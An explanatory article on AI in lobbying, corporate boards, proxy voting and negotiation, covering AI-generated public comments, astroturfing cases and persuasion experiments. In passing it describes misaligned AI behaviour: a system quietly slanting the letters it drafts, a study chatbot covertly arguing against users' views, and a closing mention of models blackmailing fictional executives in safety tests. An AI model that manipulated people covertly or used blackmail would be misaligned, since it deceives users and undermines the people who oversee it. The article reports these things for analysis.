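# AI systems as political actors in lobbying, corporate decisions and treaty negotiation

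## What does it mean for an AI system to take part in politics?

Lobbyists, companies and diplomats now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in work that is largely persuading and bargaining. Most of these systems run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text so that they can read and write. The work ranges from polishing a letter to closing a contract, and its political importance depends a good deal on how much authority people give the systems.

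A consultant fighting new rules on gas heaters in Southern California hired CiviClick, a firm that sells AI help with advocacy letters, and the regulator received more than 20,000 emails. The firm's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. The American retailer Walmart gives a chatbot its budget and needs, and the chatbot bargains with human suppliers and closes deals for things like shopping carts, according to *Negotiating with a robot*, an article from the Dutch research institute CWI. In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, told reporters that one can load data into a neural network and ask it what a diplomatic agreement would look like, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reports in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил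 Дмитриев* (2026).

### Four roles

These uses differ in what the AI system may do without a person's approval. At the low end, the system is a tool that drafts text, and a person decides what to ask for, what to keep and whether to send it. Advocacy letters and much diplomatic paperwork can be written this way. States have to read and write many resolutions, memoranda, communiqués and chairpersons' reports, and Carnegie Council's *Large Language Models (LLMs) & Diplomacy* predicts a strong impulse to pass some of this work to language models. It names transparency, inequality and "skill fade" as the concerns. Skill fade matters even when the system is only a tool, since diplomats who stop drafting may also get worse at judging drafts.

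An adviser recommends a position. Dmitriev's example begins with drafting but becomes advice when he says that one can ask the system how to make the agreement reflect Russia's position more fully. A person still decides, and Dmitriev added that people must always check the output, but some checks are more thorough than others. An official with an hour to read forty pages may approve whatever the system proposes, so that the system effectively sets the position even though the official has formal authority.

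A delegate makes or accepts offers itself, on behalf of a person, firm or state called its principal. The principal gives it a mandate, meaning instructions that set its goals, limits and authority. Walmart's chatbot is both a delegate and an AI agent, the usual name for an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps.

In the remaining role, which nobody assigns, an AI system pursues aims of its own that its developers or its principal did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment. Such a system would be exercising authority that no one gave it, and it could do so without a formal mandate. For example, a system that only drafts letters could still slant them. Nothing in the three cases above suggests that this happened.

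At present, AI is used mostly as a tool or adviser. Even Walmart (2025) says that a "co-pilot" arrangement, in which people and AI work as a team, is often the most effective, and that the company is still weighing which actions need human approval. In a Procurement Magazine interview (2026) that is otherwise enthusiastic about Pactum, the company behind Walmart's chatbot, strategic suppliers and major contracts are still said to call for human judgment.

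Questions of accountability become more serious as an AI system is given more authority. A person who signs a letter drafted by a system is responsible for it as usual. An official who follows a system's bad advice can blame the system, and outsiders will struggle to tell how much thinking the official did. When a system acts as a delegate, its deal may already bind the principal by the time anyone reads it. If the system was pursuing its own aims, the principal can truthfully say that it never wanted the result. Questions about power also become more serious with authority. Drafting help saves time for anyone who has it, but a delegate lets one large buyer bargain with many suppliers at once. Pactum says its software can negotiate with 2,000 Walmart suppliers simultaneously, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*.

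*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) studies a use that fits none of the four roles, in which a language model acts as a confidential go-between for both sides of a negotiation without representing either.

### How bargaining works

Whether a delegate has done well depends on what it could have got. Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for a machine and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These are their reservation points, the worst prices each would accept rather than walk away. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so the bargaining range is 40 wide. At a price of 80, they split the range evenly and each gains 20.

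They could agree on a different price, since both would also prefer 62 or 98 to walking away. But the even split is a common benchmark in economics, partly because it gives the price *p* that maximizes the product of the two gains, (*p* − 60) × (100 − *p*). Maximizing this product is called the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash.

Now another buyer offers the seller 70. This improves the seller's outside option, which is what a party gets if there is no deal, so the seller will no longer take less than 70. The range shrinks to 30 and the even split rises to 85. The seller is 5 better off without having argued any better. If the outside offer were above 100, the two sides could not reach a deal, however skilled they were.

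In practice each side keeps its reservation point to itself. This private information gives both a reason to bluff. A seller who invents the offer of 70 gets the same 85, provided the buyer believes it. It also makes leaks harmful. If the seller finds out that the buyer's mandate allows 100, the seller can hold out for 99, so an AI delegate that accidentally reveals the buyer's limit gives away nearly the whole range.

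When two sides negotiate only over price, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Negotiation scholars call this value claiming. Adding a second issue makes value creation possible, which means increasing the total gain before dividing it. For example, two states might disagree about a tariff cut and a quota. State A values getting its way on the tariff cut at 7 and on the quota at 3, while State B values the tariff cut at 3 and the quota at 7.

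| Deal | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They halve both issues | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A gets the tariff cut, B gets the quota | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| A gets its way on both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A gets the quota, B gets the tariff cut | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Splitting every issue in half looks fair but wastes 4 points. If the states instead trade one issue for the other, each gets 7 points, and neither has to be generous. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) call this exchange of concessions across issues log-rolling. They scored AI negotiators separately on how much value they created and how much they claimed.

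Separate scores make sense because one can improve while the other worsens. Suppose A has the tariff cut and then also insists on a quarter of the quota. A's score rises to 7.75 and B's falls to 5.25. Both still do better than if they split each issue evenly, so B might well agree, but the total drops from 14 to 13.

The states face a harder problem earlier on, because they have to discover the trade. Each must learn what the other cares about most, but revealing its own priorities is risky. If A admits that the tariff cut matters far more to it than the quota, B can pretend to care about the tariff too and demand something in return for giving way. Language models have some ability to discover these priorities. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* notes that they can bargain over several issues for many rounds and infer the other side's undisclosed priorities from the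 text of the conversation. This ability helps a delegate find trades like the one in the table, and also work out where the other side is weak.

### Bargaining for someone else

So far each party has bargained for itself. A firm or a state never does; somebody acts for it, and that somebody may want different things or know things that the principal doesn't. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. ("Agent" here has its older sense of a person who acts for another, which is why "delegate" is the safer word when AI agents are also in the picture.)

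Suppose the buyer in the machine example sends a purchasing manager who earns a bonus for every contract signed. The manager settles quickly at 95. The firm sees a price below its limit of 100 but cannot tell whether 80 was available, because it did not see the negotiation. It could write tighter instructions, monitor the talks, tie the bonus to the price or require its approval before the manager signs. Each option has drawbacks, and tight instructions can rule out a good trade that nobody foresaw.

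An AI delegate earns no bonus, but the problem remains. The principal still has to put its wishes into instructions, and cannot easily tell from the result whether a better deal was available. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites research in which language models made concessions on trades where human negotiators would have held out. A delegate that does this costs its principal money, as the bonus-seeking manager does, even if it has no selfish motive.

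In diplomacy, the principal is a group of people who disagree with each other. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), the standard account of this by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes a two-level game in which a national leader sits at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at one table, and legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the other. A move that makes sense at one table, such as raising energy prices, may be a disaster at the other, so the leader has to find something that both will accept.

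Putnam splits the process into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and at Level II, the people each negotiator represents decide whether to ratify it. Ratification covers more than a vote in parliament. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed, even if the government has signed. The only formal constraint is that the people at home must accept or reject the agreement as it stands, because any amendment reopens the talks with the other side. Putnam calls the set of agreements they would accept the "win-set".

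Larger win-sets make agreement more likely because they are more likely to overlap. Before the Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators drew up several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them. But a small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can say that the people at home would never accept further concessions. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would need the votes of at least 67 senators.

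The machine example shows both effects. If the buyer's board refuses to approve any price above 90, even though the machine is worth 100 to the firm, the range of possible prices runs from 60 to 90 and the even split falls from 80 to 75. The firm saves 5 because its negotiator cannot promise more. But if the seller had an outside offer of 95, the same board would block a deal at 97 that would leave both firms better off.

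Ratification also complicates trust. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a party breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, where a negotiator means to keep a promise but cannot. One of his examples of involuntary defection is a commitment the United States made in the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which Congress then declined to ratify. The other party can find it hard to tell the two apart, and a negotiator who has changed course may blame the legislature.

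For most of this argument, Putnam assumes that the chief negotiator has no preferences of his own and only wants a deal that his constituents will like. He later relaxes this assumption, and his opening case shows why he has to. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, in a package that also committed Jimmy Carter to freeing American oil prices. Schmidt acted reluctant throughout but privately favoured the stimulus, and the summit let him push through a policy that he would have struggled to enact on his own. This is the principal-agent problem again, with a head of government as the agent. Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, explicitly combines the two theories. He finds Putnam's account of ratification underdeveloped and treats every government as the agent of domestic principals, who differ from place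 to place and over time.

An AI system can take part in international politics by drafting a treaty, or in domestic politics by lobbying. Officials use letters and comments to judge their win-set, the range of decisions the public will accept, and advocacy can mislead them about it. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) reports that when residents of Knoxville, Tennessee, turned against the camera company Flock, a group that uses AI to rally public support helped the company. Critics accuse the group of astroturfing, or passing off organised advocacy as spontaneous public opinion.

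If a person must ratify whatever an AI delegate agrees to, the principal keeps a last chance to catch a bad deal, and the delegate can still argue that the people it represents will refuse. A delegate that can bind its principal immediately will settle faster, and the other side doesn't have to worry that the deal will be rejected at home. But unless its mandate sets a limit that the other side can see and believe, it loses the bargaining advantage that the Americans had over Panama because they needed 67 Senate votes.

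## How is AI used to lobby governments, and does it work?

Lobbyists work at Putnam's domestic table, trying to change what a government will accept. A lobbyist finds the bills and rules that matter to a client, works out what the client should want from each, writes the arguments and amendments, presents them to officials, and often tries to show that the public agrees. People now use AI for all of these tasks, though mostly not for presenting to officials. The evidence that AI can write usable text is much stronger than the evidence that the text changes what governments do.

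### Finding bills and writing to their sponsors

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) was an early test of whether AI could do part of a lobbyist's desk work, in this case judging whether a bill in the US Congress might affect a company. Nay gave an OpenAI language model the bill's title, summary and subjects, along with the company's description of its business from its annual filing. The test used 485 pairs of bills and companies for which Nay already had the right answers.

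Most of the bills were irrelevant to the company they were paired with, so always answering "no" would have been right 70.9 percent of the time. The model was right 75.1 percent of the time, or on about 20 more of the 485 bill-company pairs. Its immediate predecessor was right only 52.2 percent of the time, far worse than always answering "no". Nay also asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and considers the scores fairly well calibrated. That seems generous, because the model gave a score above 90 to 433 of the pairs and was right on 79 percent of those.

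When the model classified a bill as relevant, Nay had it write to the bill's sponsor as the company's top lawyer. One letter, for the drug company Alkermes, was about a bill requiring Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, to negotiate drug prices. The first draft warmly supported the bill, including a provision to license a drug to competitors if the price talks failed. The letter reflected the company's interests only after Nay added to the instructions that the company generally dislikes regulation and wants to maximize profits, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its proposals. The new draft still professed support but proposed that Medicare consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when negotiating prices.

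In January 2023, Nay concluded that AI could not do anywhere near the bulk of a lobbyist's job. Models have improved so much since then that his accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but accuracy is still a problem. According to the website Legis1, the Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with policy analysis, said at a June 2026 hearing that fewer than 3 percent of 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries met its standards. A summary that fails those standards may still be good enough to alert a lobbyist to a bill about drug prices, but it would be a poor basis for an amendment, where one wrong definition can change who the law covers.

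### AI-drafted bills in Congress

Some outside groups and congressional staffers use the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, according to an August 2026 Politico report described in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). The drafts go to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into workable statutes. Someone who has advised the office on the technology told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would take to write them from scratch. Four staffers who work on drafting said that AI use was becoming routine in the House.

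The office was already busy. During the Congress that ended in January 2025, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It has hired many more lawyers in recent years, but its lawyers' average experience has fallen by 22 percent, and 58 percent of them have served for less than ten years.

The claim about lost time comes from one person whom Politico does not name, so it is an informed impression, not a measurement. If it is right, AI saves time for whoever writes the draft, but the public lawyers who receive it spend more time on it than they would if they started afresh. Mistakes are also more likely to get through, because a tired lawyer with a long queue may miss an error, or a clause that only the lobbyist's client wanted.

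### Letters from constituents who do not exist

A legislator's office may doubt that an email comes from a real constituent, since anyone can send one. In 2020, Cornell University political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators reply as often to emails written by AI as to those written by people. They described the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, on these letters and had it write new ones. They sent roughly 7,200 legislators a total of 32,398 emails, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3.

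Legislators replied to the GPT-3 emails only about two percentage points less often than to emails written by people. Reply rates were nearly the same on gun control and health care. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, though the difference could easily be chance, and about four points worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. A few emails contained mistakes that revealed a machine had written them. One began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter," which made at least one legislator suspicious. Kreps and Kriner expected such mistakes to become rarer as models improved.

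A reply shows only that an office found the email credible enough to answer. Staffers answer much of the mail, so the legislator may not have read the email, let alone changed a vote because of it.

Letters to government used to be credible evidence of public opinion because writing one takes some effort, so a thousand letters suggested a thousand people who cared enough to write. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. One campaign against it generated more than 8 million of them, and one student who supported it generated 7 million with a script. Only 6 percent of all the comments were unique, as Kreps and Kriner point out, so the manipulation was easy to spot. A language model can make such manipulation harder to spot by wording every comment differently.

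### The South Coast vote

It is not certain that AI is now used to lobby governments or that it works, though the campaign against new heater rules in Southern California is often cited as proof of both.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff had spent nearly two years on two rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules set sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30 percent in 2027 to 90 percent in 2036, and put fees on gas appliances. The district estimated that the cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives.

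Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, is a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm. Its clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. Klink has not answered questions about who paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. The campaign produced more than 20,000 emails to a district where most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

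Staff had noticed that one email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. They had also noticed that several emails came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, Takemura reports. The district asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they knew about the emails. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

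Three out of five is very weak evidence about the other 20,000. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of people who knew nothing about their emails could be from about 15 to 95 percent. The five were probably not random, since someone surprised to hear about an email in their name may be more likely to write back. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times broke the story in February 2026, and GovTech republished the article as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The article describes CiviClick as an AI-powered platform but says that nobody outside the campaign knew how it had used AI. Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, though he confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. The district never established that the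 comments were AI-generated, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. If Clevinger is right, this was conventional astroturfing or, by Klink's account, ordinary campaigning. Klink says that CiviClick told residents about the high cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board.

Agency insiders believe the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board's vote, according to the republished article, whose headline is firmer than its text. Klink goes further, saying the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article, and consultants like to take credit for a win. The district's spokeswoman could not say whether the campaign had any influence. Neither GovTech nor Takemura quotes a board member saying the emails changed their vote.

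The board was under plenty of other pressure. The federal prosecutor for the region had warned that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. The gas company and its allies had urged mayors and other officials to speak out, and by Klink's count almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Around 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents among them were worried about costs. The rules would have passed 7-5 if two members had switched sides, so the emails could have been decisive, but so could several of these other pressures.

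### Investigations and similar campaigns

In February 2026, the environmental group Sierra Club, which supported the rules, joined other advocates in asking the California attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the campaign. Their statement, Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney* (2026), listed three open questions: who had funded the campaign, whose identities it had used and whether it had broken the law. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials made a similar request the following month, which also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about the case that March.

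The Bay Area campaign concerned a similar rule on gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a business group called the Bay Area Council paid a software company that uses AI, and that the company sent at least 85 of the comments. Ten people whose names appeared on comments told the San Francisco Chronicle they had never sent them. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The oil company Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and the council did not say what the money was for. If these are the comments Takemura describes, they arrived in 2025, so the donation probably came too late to have prompted them.

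In North Carolina, CiviClick produced emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to people they thought were constituents, but those people turned out to know nothing about the emails. Officials elsewhere have received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). These cases suggest that South Coast was not an isolated case. They are stronger evidence that people's names were used without their knowledge than that AI wrote the messages.

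### Can AI change minds?

Sending comments mostly serves to show how many people support a position. Lobbyists also want to persuade, and AI is now better than very good human persuaders at persuading people in live conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the public chat by text with either an AI system or a human about a British policy issue. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

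| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters competed under favourable conditions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

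The AI's main advantage was speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's minds more, and the accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little. Participants who read more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

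In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. But when researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would matter less to a lobbyist, who may only need an official to stay persuaded until next week's vote, than to someone running a long public campaign.

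In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary). A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert campaign would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

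This is partly because users rarely saw the covert arguments. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about the economy. But users who saw more of the arguments were not more persuaded, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a full discussion. Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

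### Would it work on officials?

Neither team tested its methods on legislators or regulators. Officials should be easier to reach than the public in one respect, because reading letters and hearing arguments is part of their job. A lobbyist can ask for a meeting and argue openly, the approach that worked in both experiments, instead of waiting eight weeks for the subject to come up.

Persuading officials is probably harder than persuading the public. Officials tend to know more about the issue, and in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among better-informed people, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. That is still a sizeable lead, but the participants were members of the public. An official who has spent two years writing a rule on water heaters knows far more about the subject than any of them. Officials also hear from the other side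 and have staff who can check claims, which should make a method that depends on making many claims quickly less effective. Even an official the AI persuades may vote the other way because voters or party leaders want it.

It also seems unlikely that many officials would spend 15 minutes in a text chat with a company's AI system, but some do use chatbots themselves. *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal, 2026) reports that Senator Angus King consulted Claude on his phone during an April 2026 hearing to check figures on wind and solar capacity before questioning the energy secretary. King trusts it for data but is more careful with its analysis. A lobbyist who could influence the sources such a chatbot draws on would reach officials when they want an answer, without having to ask for a meeting. Velez and colleagues did not test this, but they think biased sources could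 have larger effects than the covert instructions they studied.

### Access and trust

Many people who know lobbying would say that the hard part is getting access to busy officials and earning their trust through years of giving them reliable information, and that clients pay for this rather than for writing. AI can produce any number of letters without providing either access or trust. Nay partly agrees, since he thinks campaign donations arguably have more influence than any of the writing tasks he tested. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that AI might not be more persuasive than someone the audience already knows and trusts.

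The lack of visible results outside experiments gives the objection some support. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, we should expect to see them at work, and we don't. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that turning the ability into real influence may be hard. In lobbying, however, the absence of visible effects is weak evidence that there are none. The South Coast vote had so many possible causes that nobody can say what effect the 20,000 emails had, and the effect of a well-written briefing for one legislator would be even harder to detect.

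The objection is strongest for private lobbying, where a lobbyist needs a few particular people to take their call. There, AI mainly helps people who already have access, because it lets them prepare more briefings and amendments for the same meetings. Klink's campaign used both a well-connected firm and mass emails to influence the same vote.

The argument that lobbying depends on access and trust is much weaker for public comments, because an agency that invites them gives everyone access and counts messages from people it has never met. Nay suggested in 2023 that AI lobbying could attract less notice and have more effect at state and local level, and the South Coast, Bay Area and North Carolina campaigns all targeted regional or county bodies. Trust still plays some part in such campaigns. Officials give weight to a letter because it comes from a resident, and anyone who puts a resident's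 name on a letter takes advantage of that.

AI-generated comments may not work for long, because officials who suspect fakes will start to discount all comments. The South Coast district is considering a system to verify that a human is behind each comment, and a California bill, SB 1159, would let agencies ignore comments generated by AI. Planning Magazine reports that Dylan Plummer, a campaign adviser at the Sierra Club, worries that such safeguards will also discourage real people from taking part. Many residents can only be heard through written comments, while companies with lobbyists can still ask for meetings.

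## What part can AI play in a company's decisions and deals?

Before a company hires a lobbyist or signs a contract, the people who run it have to agree on its goals, and they rarely do at first. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve the biggest decisions, and executives divide money and jobs among departments. Each group needs something from the others, so they bargain over budgets, strategy and appointments. Like the buyer and seller of the machine, they have outside options and private information. A head of sales who could leave for a competitor may get a larger budget because of that option. A shareholder who dislikes the strategy can sell the shares or try to vote the directors out.

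AI can change these outside options. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a chief executive who asked Diligent, which makes software for boards, whether its AI could cost half as much as a director. "I want to make them nervous," he said. He was half joking, and shareholders usually decide who sits on a board, but such a threat might work on directors who think they owe their seats to the chief executive.

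### Agendas, information and votes

Somebody chooses which options a company's directors vote on, and in what order. Suppose three directors must pick one use for spare cash: a new factory, an acquisition, or a buyback of the company's own shares. Ana ranks them factory, acquisition, buyback. Ben ranks them acquisition, buyback, factory, and Chloe ranks them buyback, factory, acquisition. They vote between two of the options, then between the winner and the third.

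| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory or acquisition | Factory | Factory or buyback | Buyback |
| Acquisition or buyback | Acquisition | Acquisition or factory | Factory |
| Buyback or factory | Buyback | Buyback or acquisition | Acquisition |

When a board's preferences run in a circle, any option can win, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result. Such preferences may be uncommon, and a director who sees the manipulation coming can vote tactically. A simpler use of the same power is to leave an item off the agenda.

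Information matters at least as much, since directors can only weigh the risks they hear about. Influence also comes from speaking for a group. A production manager who tells the board that the engineers will never accept a merger is claiming that they have a small win-set, Putnam's term for the set of deals a group would accept. The board may have no quick way to check the claim.

AI can now act as a critic of a company's plans. Birchall reports that one chief executive has it play an activist investor, who buys a stake in a company to press for changes, and that a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks it to argue against every deal. This is useful when nobody wants to annoy a colleague. But no investor has authorized the AI to speak for them, and a board could mistake the AI's arguments for its shareholders' views.

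### AI systems in the boardroom

Most AI in boardrooms has no formal role. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 share index to acknowledge using an AI agent for board work. Its directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings. They can ignore its suggestions, but when it helps plan an agenda, it helps them use the power that the table illustrates. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job.

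In February 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi investment group, announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would become a board observer (IHC, 2024). According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence Board Observer appointed by International Holding Board of Directors*, Aiden can contribute to meetings but has no vote. The directors can therefore disregard anything it produces. Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* (2025) reports that a second version gave the board strategic recommendations at its meeting on the first-quarter 2025 results. IHC's press releases credit Aiden with better decisions, but the company is praising its own project. A fair test would give the same papers to similar boards with and without the system and compare what they decided.

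An AI system called SKAI joined the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, as a voting member on 26 September 2025. The government is the fund's only shareholder and chooses its board, which the prime minister chairs. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent digital member that has voting rights and analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. Birchall reports that, according to the fund's chief executive, SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting.

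The attendance record in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. The board had only six human members for the first four of those seven, so SKAI would have had the deciding vote if they had split evenly. After a seventh person joined in December, SKAI could at most turn a four-to-three majority into a tie if everyone voted. The record does not show how SKAI voted, and close votes are probably rare on a board that the government appoints and the prime minister leads.

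SKAI's formal authority is also in doubt. Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors, as the lawyer Yersain Ospanov explains in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). The fund replied to an association of minority shareholders that, under the special law that governs it, the board consists of whoever the sole shareholder elects. Ospanov answers that this provision covers who elects the directors, not who is eligible. The country's financial regulator also says the appointment is illegal, according to Birchall, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. The fund first presented SKAI as an independent director, but in its later list of members, in *Board of Directors*, it names four people as independent directors and SKAI only as a member.

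The other directors can outvote SKAI and the government can remove it, but the staff who run it may have more day-to-day control than either. Ospanov points out that people have to upload its documents, set up its part in meetings and sign ballots for it when the board votes without gathering. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 that way. Someone who chooses which documents SKAI receives could change its vote without the board noticing.

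### Deciding how to vote shares

Shareholders elect directors and vote on matters such as executive pay and mergers, but most people who own shares through a fund leave the voting to the fund's manager. Large managers have long relied on proxy advisers, firms that study each proposal and recommend how to vote. The two biggest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

The American bank JPMorgan Chase has stopped using proxy advisers for US companies and now uses an in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ, instead. The platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to the managers who run the bank's funds, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

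Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), Proxy IQ can only advise, and people still decide how to vote. Committees that include senior staff approve the voting rules each year. Some rules fix the vote for a given type of proposal unless staff override them, and the bank keeps a record of each override. Staff judge other proposals, including those on pay and mergers, case by case. For these, an employee called a proxy administrator decides whether to refer the vote to the portfolio managers or rely on the bank's experience of similar votes. Portfolio managers who disagree can vote their clients' shares in opposite ways.

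Its advice could still have a lot of influence. If each of 3,000 meetings had ten items, the bank would face 30,000 decisions, and staff could examine only a small share of them closely. Proxy advisers had the same advantage, and Banking Dive reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, complained of their "undue influence". Bringing the recommendations in-house gives some of that influence to whoever decides how Proxy IQ weighs the data.

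Under its April 2026 guidelines, the bank still leaves some voting decisions to outside voting services, including those for certain index funds and some votes where it has a conflict of interest. Yet in an internal memo quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, the bank claims to "fully eliminate any reliance" on external proxy advisers in US voting.

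### How a summary can settle a decision

An AI system can influence a company's decisions without a vote or a seat on the board. Suppose two departments compete for the same $10 million. Marketing's plan has a 55 percent chance of bringing in $18 million and otherwise brings in nothing, so it would bring in $9.9 million on average, slightly less than it costs. Operations' plan will bring in $11 million for certain. The chief executive has no time to read either department's forty pages and asks an AI adviser for a summary. The adviser gives only the most likely result of each plan, $18 million for marketing and $11 million for operations. Both figures are correct, but the chief executive picks the worse plan because the summary leaves out the 45 percent chance that marketing's plan brings in nothing.

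The adviser in this example shortened two documents badly, with no aims of its own. If it does the same every quarter, it will keep moving money towards departments that take risks. Some models have blackmailed fictional executives in safety tests. A habit like the adviser's could do a company real harm without any bad intent, and it would be much harder to spot than blackmail.

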